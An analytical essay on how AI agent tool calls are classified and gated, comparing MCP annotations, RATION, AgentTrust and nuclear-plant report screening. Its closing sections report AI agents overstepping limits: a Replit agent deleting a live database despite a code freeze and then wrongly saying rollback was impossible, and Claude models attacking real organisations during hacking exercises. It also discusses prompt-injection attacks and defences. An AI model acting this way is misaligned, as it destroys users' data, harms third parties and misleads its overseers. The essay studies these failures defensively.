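A false annotation can do more damage than a missing one. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, tells them never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

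Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. A partial answer is that a client needs less trust to act on a warning than on a reassurance. If it believes an unknown server that marks a tool as destructive, it shows at most one unnecessary prompt, but if it believes a read-only label, it may drop the prompt altogether. A cautious client could let unknown servers raise a tool's class but never lower it, a stricter version of the rule for expert panels at US nuclear plants. Such a client would gain almost nothing from their annotations, because the defaults are already the most cautious settings.

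According to the March post, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. A user who installs a server to check the weather has in effect accepted all its safety labels, probably without seeing them.

The post also reports that many servers have no annotations, though it gives no count. MCP's own "Everything" server, a reference example for developers, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools before olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, proposed labels for all of them. The maintainers merged the change in May 2026. One demonstration server can't show how common omissions are across thousands of others, but it does suggest that carelessness is not the only cause, since developers who copied the official example would have copied its gaps.

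Counting missing labels would be fairly easy, because a server that offers tools has to list them on request, and the list shows which annotations are absent. In the C# library, for instance, the "destructive" field can be true, false or empty, so an auditor can tell a tool that somebody judged harmless from one that nobody judged. Counting false labels takes much more work, because the auditor has to read each tool's code or run it and see what changes.

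### Two tiers, or reversibility and impact

SemaClaw sorts tools by where they come from. Internal tools come with the framework, do jobs such as searching the agent's memory, and run without the user's approval. External tools include file operations, calls to outside services and any server the user installed. By default, the framework pauses the agent before every external call and sends the user a message with the tool's name, the proposed details and the reason for the call. The user can approve, refuse or modify the call.

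*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate whose rules depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. The gate first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then automatically allows actions on a second list. A person reviews everything else, including actions that nobody anticipated.

Huang and Zhou do not assign particular actions to classes. The right-hand column below is one reasonable way to apply their two criteria.

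| Action | SemaClaw | Reversibility and impact |
|---|---|---|
| Search the agent's own memory | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Check the weather through a server the user installed | Asks | Goes ahead |
| Send a message with a built-in tool | Goes ahead | Asks, since nobody can reliably take it back |
| Delete a file that has a backup | Asks | Goes ahead, or asks if the file is important |
| Delete the only copy of a company's accounts | Asks | Asks or refuses |

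SemaClaw's rule is hard to misapply because a tool's origin is a fact that needs no judgement. But origin is only a rough guide to harm, and the rule treats a weather tool the same as one that accesses the company's accounts. Zhu and colleagues justify the lenient tier by arguing that internal tools cannot affect anything outside the agent's own environment, yet their list of built-in, pre-authorised functions includes outbound messages. This exception is minor if the messages go only to the user's own chat, but messaging needs a stricter class if it can reach other people.

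Reversibility and impact are more relevant criteria, but assessing them requires information that the call doesn't contain. The same deletion can be trivial or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists, and the client may be unable to check. Huang and Zhou add that broad categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the rules hard to maintain.

### Who assigns the class and what enforces it

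*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposal from three IBM employees, is the closest of these schemes to nuclear practice. An organisation first lists its agent's capabilities in a risk register and links each one to a risk. Programmers then write the corresponding rules as code, which checks every call while the agent runs. Some risks carry a tag that sends the action to a person. In the paper's example, a medical agent may read patient records, but a clinician has to approve any recommendation to change a patient's treatment.

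| Scheme | Who assigns the class | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP annotations | The server's developer | The client, to whatever extent its developer chose |
| SemaClaw | The framework's developers, by the tool's origin | The framework, which pauses before the call |
| Huang and Zhou's gate | Whoever writes the two lists of rules | A routing step before each action |
| AGENTSAFE | The organisation that deploys the agent | Policy code, with a person for tagged risks |

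With MCP annotations, the person who assigns the class knows the tool best but also has an interest in the product running smoothly, and may never meet the people who bear the risk. AGENTSAFE has the class assigned by the organisation that would suffer from a mistake. Its weak point is the register, because the code sends an action to a person when the action matches a tagged risk, and a capability that the team forgot to list may never match one. Salem's trip breakers were similarly missing from an equipment list.

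Khan and colleagues also propose controls that, like Boeing's redesigned plug, do not depend on a flag. They would give the medical agent read-only credentials, so it could not alter a record even if everyone had forgotten to classify that action. Because annotations do not guarantee anything, the Model Context Protocol post likewise advises anyone who needs a guarantee that data cannot leave to use network restrictions or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

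### Approval fatigue

An approval gate can work as designed and still give no protection if the person approving requests has stopped reading them. Huang and Zhou call this "approval fatigue" and describe users who approve by reflex, but they do not measure it. Zhu and colleagues similarly assert, without figures, that asking for approval of every call would make an agent unusable. Both claims are plausible, but both also justify the designs described in the same papers.

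People's behavior provides some indirect evidence. According to the March post, developers who build autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which makes prompts about changes unnecessary because the agent cannot make any. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission levels, and the loosest has no gates. The salt truck at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lost its automatic fire suppression because the system kept going off by accident, and a user tired of prompts can give up protection just as easily. But these examples show only that people dislike interruptions, not how many dangerous calls a tired person approves.

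Whether it is safer to prompt a reviewer less often depends on how much attention the reviewer loses as prompts increase and how many dangerous calls the sorting step misses. Suppose a reviewer who sees only a few prompts a day catches 90% of the dangerous calls among them, and the sorting step fails to flag 2% of dangerous calls. The reviewer then catches 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of all dangerous calls. A system that asks about every call is safer only if its reviewer can catch more than 88.2% while reading hundreds of prompts a day, which few people could do. But if the sorting step misses 30% of dangerous calls, the first reviewer catches only 63%, and even a fairly inattentive reviewer who sees every call might catch more. An organisation therefore needs to know how many dangerous calls its sorting step misses before it cuts the number of prompts.

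### A 2% omission rate over 50 steps

An agent may take 50 steps to finish a job that a maintenance planner would put on one work order. If each step independently has a 2% chance of omitted classification, the chance that all 50 receive a class is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one omission is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

At an omission rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one omission is 18% over ten steps and 98% over 200. Keeping that chance below 5% over 50 steps would require an omission rate of about 0.1% per step.

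The average number of omissions in those 50 steps is still only one, and how much it matters depends on the step. If only five of the 50 steps could do harm, the chance of an omission among those five is about 10%. Under a strict default, an omission causes an extra prompt, and the step still gets checked.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because MCP attaches annotations to tools rather than to individual calls. If the agent makes all 50 calls with one tool, and there is a 2% chance that the tool's developer forgot the label, then there is a 2% chance that all 50 calls lack it and a 98% chance that none do. The average is still one omission per task, but the omissions occur together, as with the 84 thin bolts on the British Airways windscreen. Checking a sample of tasks is less likely to reveal such a fault, but a single correction fixes it.

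### Minor actions that add up

A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action is classified correctly. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to restart a service. One restart is a routine repair. If the agent restarts the service every two minutes and each restart takes one minute, the service is down half the time, even though every restart complies with the rules. Similarly, a limit of $200 per payment does not stop an agent from paying 30 invoices of $150 each, a total of $4,500.

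Mechanics at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant treated the salt truck's leaks as separate small repairs, and nobody assessed them together. Similarly, a harmful task may avoid the permission class it would receive as a whole if someone divides it into ordinary-looking steps.

Other risks come from combining actions. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that a stranger has put in a web page or an email. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the risk of a tool that searches emails therefore depends on the other tools in the session.

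One remedy is a label that persists between steps. The client could mark the whole session as tainted once an agent has read untrusted content, then ask for approval before any later call that might send data out. MCP does not carry such a label from call to call, and since July it has had no sessions to connect its requests. A server that needs to link two calls, for example to keep track of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier and relies on it to pass the identifier back.

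A safety label kept only in the model's working text can be lost during a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software replaces earlier steps with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can silently drop a constraint the user stated at the start, and that later steps then build on the error. SemaClaw summarizes when the text reaches 75% of the model's capacity, then restores the agent's standing rules and its list of pending tasks. This protects rules saved in a file, but a limit the user mentioned only in conversation still depends on the summary, much as knowledge of the missing valve on Piper Alpha depended on a shift handover. It is safer to keep the label in the surrounding program, where summarizing cannot remove it.

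### How RATION keeps count

RATION does this with running totals. Its developers, at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, took the idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON proposed that decisions about access to information should explicitly account for how much risk is acceptable.

The software first needs records of earlier tasks, which it groups by purpose. It lists the tools used in each group and records three quantities for each task: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that changed data or contacted an outside party, and the amount of text the model processed. The limit for each quantity is normally its 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the earlier tasks did not exceed.

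When a new request arrives, a language model picks the matching group and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. An ordinary program with fixed rules then checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the group's list. If a call would take one of the three totals over its limit, the program instead holds it and prompts the agent to reread the request and reconsider.

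After each such hold, the limit rises by half. If similar tasks rarely needed more than eight changes, RATION holds the ninth. The limit then becomes 12, and the agent can make the ninth change by proposing it again. RATION next holds the thirteenth change and raises the limit to 18. These limits make the agent pause, but they never stop one that keeps proposing the held change. Du and colleagues designed the tests to run without people, and they expect a product with human users to ask the user instead.

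Requests that fit no group get all the available tools and the highest limits of any group. This lenient default applies to the unfamiliar tasks for which RATION has the least evidence about what is normal.

### What the tests found

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. They built the limits from four-fifths of the user requests and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had covered every request. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 for the DTap collection and GPT-4.1 for the others. They chose these older models partly because attacks on them still succeed often enough for an improvement to be measurable.

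| Test collection | Attacks that succeeded, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION had little effect on how much work agents completed. The largest fall was five points, on AgentDyn, well within the margin of error of about 12 points. Some of the 13 rival defences blocked more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but they also blocked much of the legitimate work. One cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also dropped, to 27.3%. About one in six attacks still succeeded against RATION on DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks.

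Counting across steps produced only part of this improvement. The researchers switched on the rules in stages for AgentDyn and for the telecoms tasks in DTap.

| Rules in force | Successful attacks, DTap telecoms | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
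| Plus limits from earlier tasks | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of running total, in the third and fifth rows, account for about a third of the reduction on AgentDyn but about 7% on the telecoms tasks. Adding the rules in another order might change these shares. Most of the benefit came from checking single actions against the user's request, which needs no memory of earlier steps. The last stage also lowered the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

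A smaller experiment is closer to the problem of accumulation because it involved no attacker. Agents requested a web page that did not exist, and some then probed other addresses the user had never mentioned. This happened in 83.3% of runs without protection, 25.0% with the best rival defence and none with RATION. The published rates for this test are all multiples of one-twelfth, so it may have involved as few as 12 runs for each defence.

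### What the totals leave out

RATION's totals measure activity, which is only a rough proxy for harm. Adding a line to a calendar and deleting a customer database each count as one change. An agent that takes one very harmful action early in a task will not exceed any total, so only the user's stated limits or the list of permitted tools could stop it. Du and colleagues track the three quantities separately and suggest that particular industries add their own measures. A bank, for instance, might add up the money transferred.

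The limits will also put some harmless tasks on hold. About 5% of ordinary tasks exceed the 95th percentile for any one quantity, so if new tasks resemble the old ones, limits on three quantities would trigger at least one hold in 5% to 15% of ordinary tasks. Sending every hold to a person would add to approval fatigue. Setting the limits at the 99th percentile would reduce the range to between 1% and 3%, but would let unusual behaviour run for longer.

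Like an MCP client, RATION depends on information about each tool. A language model uses the tool's description to classify it as read-only or not, and wrongly labelling a tool read-only would leave its calls out of the count of changes. The rules can check little about a tool that accepts any command. RATION also treats tool descriptions as trustworthy. When the researchers allowed attackers to adapt to RATION, up to 15.7% of attacks on the telecoms tasks succeeded, mainly through altered descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each task cut this to 1.2%.

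Finally, the totals reset with each task. If a user makes ten requests in a day, an agent could restart the same service a few times under each one without reaching any limit.

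## Software that judges the class itself

Most permission schemes for AI agents depend on labels that people assign in advance. A program could instead read each report or proposed action and assign the class itself, so nobody would have to remember to do it. US nuclear plants have tried this with condition reports, which employees file when they notice a problem.

### How a program learns to screen reports

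Condition reports can describe anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. Plants must promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality", so somebody has to screen every report for importance.

Screening reports by hand takes a lot of work. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the software vendor Nuclearn wrote, describes a plant with about 9,000 reports a year. Five or six people screened them at four meetings a week, with input from 20 to 30 others, at a cost of about $112 per report. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost of the process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

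To automate screening, developers collect thousands of old reports along with the class that staff gave each one. The program adjusts itself until its output matches those decisions as closely as possible. For a new report, it produces a confidence score, such as a 70% probability that the condition is adverse to quality. Developers must leave out any field that staff fill in after screening, or the program will learn to rely on information that a new report doesn't yet contain.

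Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021), in *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, describe a system for the power company Exelon. It compares the words and short phrases in a report with those in earlier important and unimportant reports. A neural network combines the result with the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report raises a nuclear safety issue. The final score determines who looks at the report next:

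- below 50%, nobody reviews it further;
- from 50% to 80%, a system engineer assesses it;
- above 80%, it goes to a committee.

This system assigns a class to every report it receives, which rules out omission. But an important report can score below 50%, and the system then under-classifies it without anyone seeing the error.

### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 reports matter to safety. A program that marks every report unimportant is 98% accurate but misses all 200. EPRI gives a similar split for report severity, about 98% to 2%. In Exelon's data, adverse reports were rarer, at 0.1% to 0.2%, and Alvey and colleagues point out that a program could be 99.8% accurate without ever finding a problem.

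Two other measures separate the kinds of error:

Miss rate = important reports marked unimportant ÷ all important reports

False-alarm rate = unimportant reports marked important ÷ all unimportant reports

| Hypothetical program | Missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything unimportant | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 98.0% |
| Marks everything important | 0 (0%) | 9,800 (100%) | 2.0% |
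| Makes some errors of both kinds | 20 (10%) | 490 (5%) | 94.9% |

Only the third program is any use, and it is less accurate than the first.

Developers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the confidence the program needs to handle a report without a person. In EPRI's example, each correctly automated report saves $100 and each error costs $2,400, so automation breaks even at a confidence of 2,400 ÷ (2,400 + 100) = 96%. This calculation is weak because it assigns every error the same cost. For a missed fault that cost $1 million, the required confidence would be 99.99%. EPRI does advise plants to start with a threshold above the break-even point, partly because a program's stated confidence is almost always somewhat wrong.

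### What the plants reported

Exelon's neural network alone missed 6% of real issues on test data. The combined system missed 2%, but 20% of the reports it flagged were false alarms, up from 3%.

That 20% is a share of the flagged reports. A false-alarm rate is a share of the unimportant reports, so the two differ, and the 20% depends on the proportion of important reports in the test data. In the plant with 200 important reports out of 10,000, a program with a 2% miss rate catches 196. If 20% of its flags are false, it raises 49 false alarms. But if the developers had measured the 20% on a test set with equal numbers of important and unimportant reports, the false-alarm rate would be 24.5%, and the same program would raise about 2,400 false alarms at the plant.

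EPRI's survey describes two attempts at unnamed utilities. One utility built a program with its own staff, reached about 79% accuracy and judged that too low for automation. The plant with 9,000 reports a year used IBM's Watson software, which eventually reached 96.9% accuracy on whether a condition was adverse to quality. If only 2% of the plant's reports were adverse, marking every report as not adverse would be 98% accurate, so the share of adverse conditions that the software misses matters more than its accuracy. EPRI also reports that the cost of screening fell to about $13 per report. The software's annual fee of $125,000 alone comes to about $14 per report, so EPRI's figure apparently leaves out the time that staff still spend.

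A third utility was more cautious, and for nearly two years its program only made recommendations. In summer 2021 the utility let the program screen about 20% of its 20,000 yearly reports without a person, and EPRI reports 100% accuracy on their severity. Each of these reports still went to a management review, where people could notice a mistake. However, reviewers who expect minor reports may read them quickly. EPRI found no specific quality control method at any of the utilities, and most relied on people checking almost all of the program's output.

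EPRI recommends that plants eventually send 5% to 10% of automated reports through ordinary screening as well, without telling the screeners which ones they are. This works well for measuring common errors but would often miss rare ones. If 4 of 4,000 automated reports were important, a 10% sample would have about a 34% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴).

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a screening program called MIRACLE, which could serve many plants. Alvey and colleagues tested how well such models transfer between two utilities. On the first utility's reports, its own model scored 84% and the other utility's model scored 75%. On the second utility's reports, its own model scored 90% and the other scored 77%. A model trained on both sets did at least as well as each utility's own, which is a good reason to pool data. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues claim in *MIRACLE*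 that the program performs 5% better than competing products, but they give no test to support this. By 2024 the laboratory had extended its screening project to other work decisions at plants, according to Idaho Business Review's *How computer and data scientists are enhancing the nuclear industry with AI* (2024).

### Learning from past decisions

These programs learn from labels that record what staff decided, which is not always what the hazard warranted. EPRI estimates from experience that people get 1% to 2% of highly important fields wrong. Scattered mistakes do limited harm because the program learns from the majority of labels, but it learns a consistent mistake as the rule.

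A program trained on Salem's other work orders for the trip breakers, all correctly flagged, might well have marked the one from January 1983 as a possible error. One trained on the purchase orders would probably have repeated the buyers' mistakes.

A program can also go wrong when the plant changes. Staff who hear that a system is now safety-related can adjust at once, but the program needs new examples. Even renaming a department can disrupt its predictions. Reports unlike any in the training data are a particular danger because many programs cannot detect that they are unusual and may misclassify them with high confidence. EPRI recommends a separate check that sends unusual reports to a person. It also warns developers never to train a program on its own past decisions, since this raises its confidence without giving it new information.

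These limits make a program more attractive as a second screener than as a replacement for staff. If staff omit the flag on 2% of the jobs that need it and a program does the same, replacing the staff with the program does not reduce omissions. If both screen every job and either can raise the flag, only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of those jobs go unflagged, provided that their mistakes are independent. If flagged jobs then go through three checks that each miss 10% of errors, the share of errors that gets through falls from about 2.1% to 0.14%. The true benefit would be smaller, because a program trained on the staff's decisions will repeat some of their mistakes. The program would also cost nearly as much as screening by hand.

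Neither screener can classify something that nobody has written down, such as the opening of the door plug at Boeing's factory.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

A new AI agent has no archive of past decisions like a nuclear plant's, but its developers can ask a general-purpose language model whether an action is dangerous. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how closely an agent's actions match that judgement in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*.

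They ran agents in a simulation where a language model plays the part of the tools, so that no real files or money were at stake. From 934 recorded runs they selected 328 that contained a risky action. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. Each run supplied material for three tests:

- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
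- **Identification:** the model reads the full record of instructions, tool calls and results, and says whether it contains a risk.
- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and continues the task. Another language model scores the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

All nine models passed the knowledge test at least 98% of the time. The average pass rate was 78.2% for identification and 13.3% for execution. The table shows four of the models, with two remedies the researchers applied to the execution test.

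| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The scores for knowledge and identification are less impressive than they look, because every case contained a risk and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on both. These tests measure missed risks but not false alarms. The execution scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already done something risky.

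The drop from knowledge to identification is stronger evidence because both tests used the same cases. A model that recognised the danger in a two-line summary often missed it in the full record. Similarly, a planner may know what a trip breaker is for but not think of it while filling in a work order.

The verifier is a second copy of the same language model that checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. First, another step rewrites the detailed record as a short general description, similar to the summaries in the knowledge test. If the verifier rejects the action, the agent proposes another. The average pass rate rose from 14% to 69% across the eight models tested with the verifier. Safety instructions alone raised it to 45%, which is more than half of the improvement.

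The verifier is a copy of the agent's model and evidently shares some of its blind spots, because about three in ten cases still failed. But the verifier only looks for risk, while the agent is also trying to finish the job. The verifier did not simply block everything, since helpfulness scores for most models stayed about the same as with safety instructions alone. Tang and colleagues found that one round of criticism brought most of the benefit.

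More capable models did not show a consistently smaller gap between identification and execution, but nine models provide only weak evidence about a trend. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their pass rates should not be applied to current models.

### AgentTrust and the unknown action

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that judges each tool call just before an agent makes it. The program identifies the type of action, assigns one of five risk levels from "none" to "critical", and returns a verdict. "Allow" and "warn" let the action go ahead, "block" stops it, and "review" sends it to a person or a further check. The program relies mainly on 170 written rules. It allows an agent to delete a project's downloaded code libraries, for example, but not the entire disk.

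AgentTrust has ten named types of action, such as deleting a file or querying a database, and an eleventh called "unknown". Labelling an action "unknown" doesn't stop it by itself. AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or warning pattern, unless the operator has changed the default to "review". If the software that evaluates an action crashes, however, the verdict is "review", which delays the action instead of allowing it.

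Yang tested the program on 300 scenarios and then on another 630, and compared it with other methods. In this test a miss is an action labelled "block" that gets "allow" or "warn", and a false alarm is an action labelled "allow" that gets anything else. These are the results for the larger set:

| Method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden text patterns | 37.9% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
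| NeMo Guardrails, a tool designed for chatbots | 55.1% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, alone | 85.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Yang writes that AgentTrust beats the other methods on every measure, but the table contradicts this. DeepSeek-V3 by itself missed about a quarter as many dangerous actions as the rules did, with only slightly more false alarms. The rules' main advantage is that they take about two milliseconds per action, compared with more than a second for DeepSeek-V3.

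Adding the language model to the rules lowered accuracy by about five points but cut the misses from 22 of 344 dangerous actions to one. False alarms rose only from four to nine, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from elsewhere, probably from actions labelled "warn" that the language model would have blocked. Such over-classification annoys users but is usually safer than a miss.

More than half of the 630 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. If 200 of 10,000 tool calls were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the rules alone would miss about 13 dangerous calls and raise about 206 false alarms. Adding the language model would reduce the misses to about one but increase the false alarms to about 470. That is an improvement only if the people who answer the extra prompts still read them.

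The real miss rate is probably higher than these figures suggest. Yang wrote the rules and also labeled the first set of scenarios, without a second person to check the labels. When a scenario in the larger set exposed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. He acknowledges that the result does not show how the program would handle entirely new actions.

The tests also presented every action on its own, so switching off AgentTrust's component for detecting dangerous sequences made no difference to the results. An example of such a sequence is reading a password file, encoding its contents and sending them to an outside address.

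## Two failures of labels in AI agent work, 2025 and 2026

AgentTrust's tests used simulated actions, but AI agents have also damaged real systems after people gave them a label to work by. In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The instruction was clear, but apparently nothing enforced it. In 2026 AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during exercises that their instructions falsely described as simulations. The company testing the models had relaxed other protections because it believed that description.

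### The deleted database

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app for a database of business contacts. According to an article reposted under the title *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, both the app and the database were on Replit.

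On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live production database. Fortune (2025) reports that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

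The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. But he got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he could have lost the data permanently.

The agent also said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

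### Whether anything enforced the freeze

An administrator can enforce a code freeze by withdrawing everyone's permission to change the live system. Lemkin's freeze appears to have been an instruction typed into a chat, although Fortune calls it a "protective measure". He told the agent to freeze the code, and the deletion went through anyway. Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, which suggests that they did not already have a switch that did this.

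Lemkin also had earlier warnings. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". Tom's Hardware reports that he had already objected to unrequested changes and invented data. This account relies entirely on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply. Technical records could show a control that neither man mentioned, but any such control failed to stop the deletion.

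The freeze was therefore much like the entry in Boeing's online tracker that called for a removal record. The freeze was correct, and the agent had received it, but it was not connected to the agent's permissions.

### Access to live data

Developers normally keep a development database, with test data, separate from the production database, which holds live data. Masad wrote that an agent on Replit "in development deleted data from the production database", and that this should never be possible.

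The agent's behaviour was clearly part of the cause, since it would have left the database alone if it had followed the instruction. But Replit could not safely rely only on the agent to follow instructions, because the chance of at least one lapse grows over a long task, as it does with omitted labels. An agent that breaks a freeze in one of every 1,000 actions has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 actions.

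Excessive access better explains the size of the loss. If the agent had been able to reach only a development copy, the same violation of the freeze would have destroyed some test data. A clearer or more emphatic freeze would have helped much less, because Lemkin's instruction was already unambiguous.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and the planning mode. Separation is the most useful of these because it works even if the user never thinks to declare a freeze, whereas the user presumably has to choose the planning mode. But finished changes still have to reach the live system, and an agent with permission to transfer them could damage live data in the process. This description of the changes is based on Masad's own statements.

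### Hacking exercises with a live connection

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can hack. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an Israeli startup, builds and runs such exercises for several of the largest AI companies.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during Irregular's exercises. The machines had a live internet connection, although the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

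Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the access was unintentional. It adds that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers. The companies may therefore have had no shared record, checked by both, of whether a particular exercise was supposed to be isolated.

Irregular had also given one exercise's target a company name that it believed was fictional, but the name matched a real website.

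| Model | Harm | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into the company whose name matched and reached live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then broke into a security company | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
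| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to finish. It tried eight times to leave the task, failed, and then attacked a third party's machine. If the model had been able to quit, it might not have attacked, even with the internet connection open.

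### Protections that relied on isolation

Anthropic's released models come with classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts at hacking. For these exercises the company turned the classifiers off to measure what the models could do without them. It acknowledged in July that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

Other protections were also weak. The prompts did not limit where a model could search for the hidden text. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The models kept their safety training, but that training is less likely to restrain a model that has been told its environment is simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

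This resembles the case of three checks that depended on one flag. The false description of the exercises as isolated made it seem reasonable to run them without classifiers, and it probably made the models less careful. It does not excuse the lack of limits in the prompt or of live monitoring, which Anthropic could have used even in an environment it believed was sealed.

Reviewing a sample of transcripts was a poor way to find the problem. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.9⁶), and a reviewer would still have had to recognise the attack as real. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring tools also flag hacking that is part of the exercise.

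These difficulties concern reading transcripts. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run would probably have exposed the open connection without anyone having to judge the model's behaviour. Experts cited in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* also thought monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the exercise.

The April incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

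### How much the false description explains

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of the models' alignment. At the end of August, it identified failures of both kinds. In September, it withdrew its strongest claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

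Researchers at the company had by then rerun the models from points within the original transcripts, with edited evidence. Their results differ between models.

A missing label explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented some of the harm.

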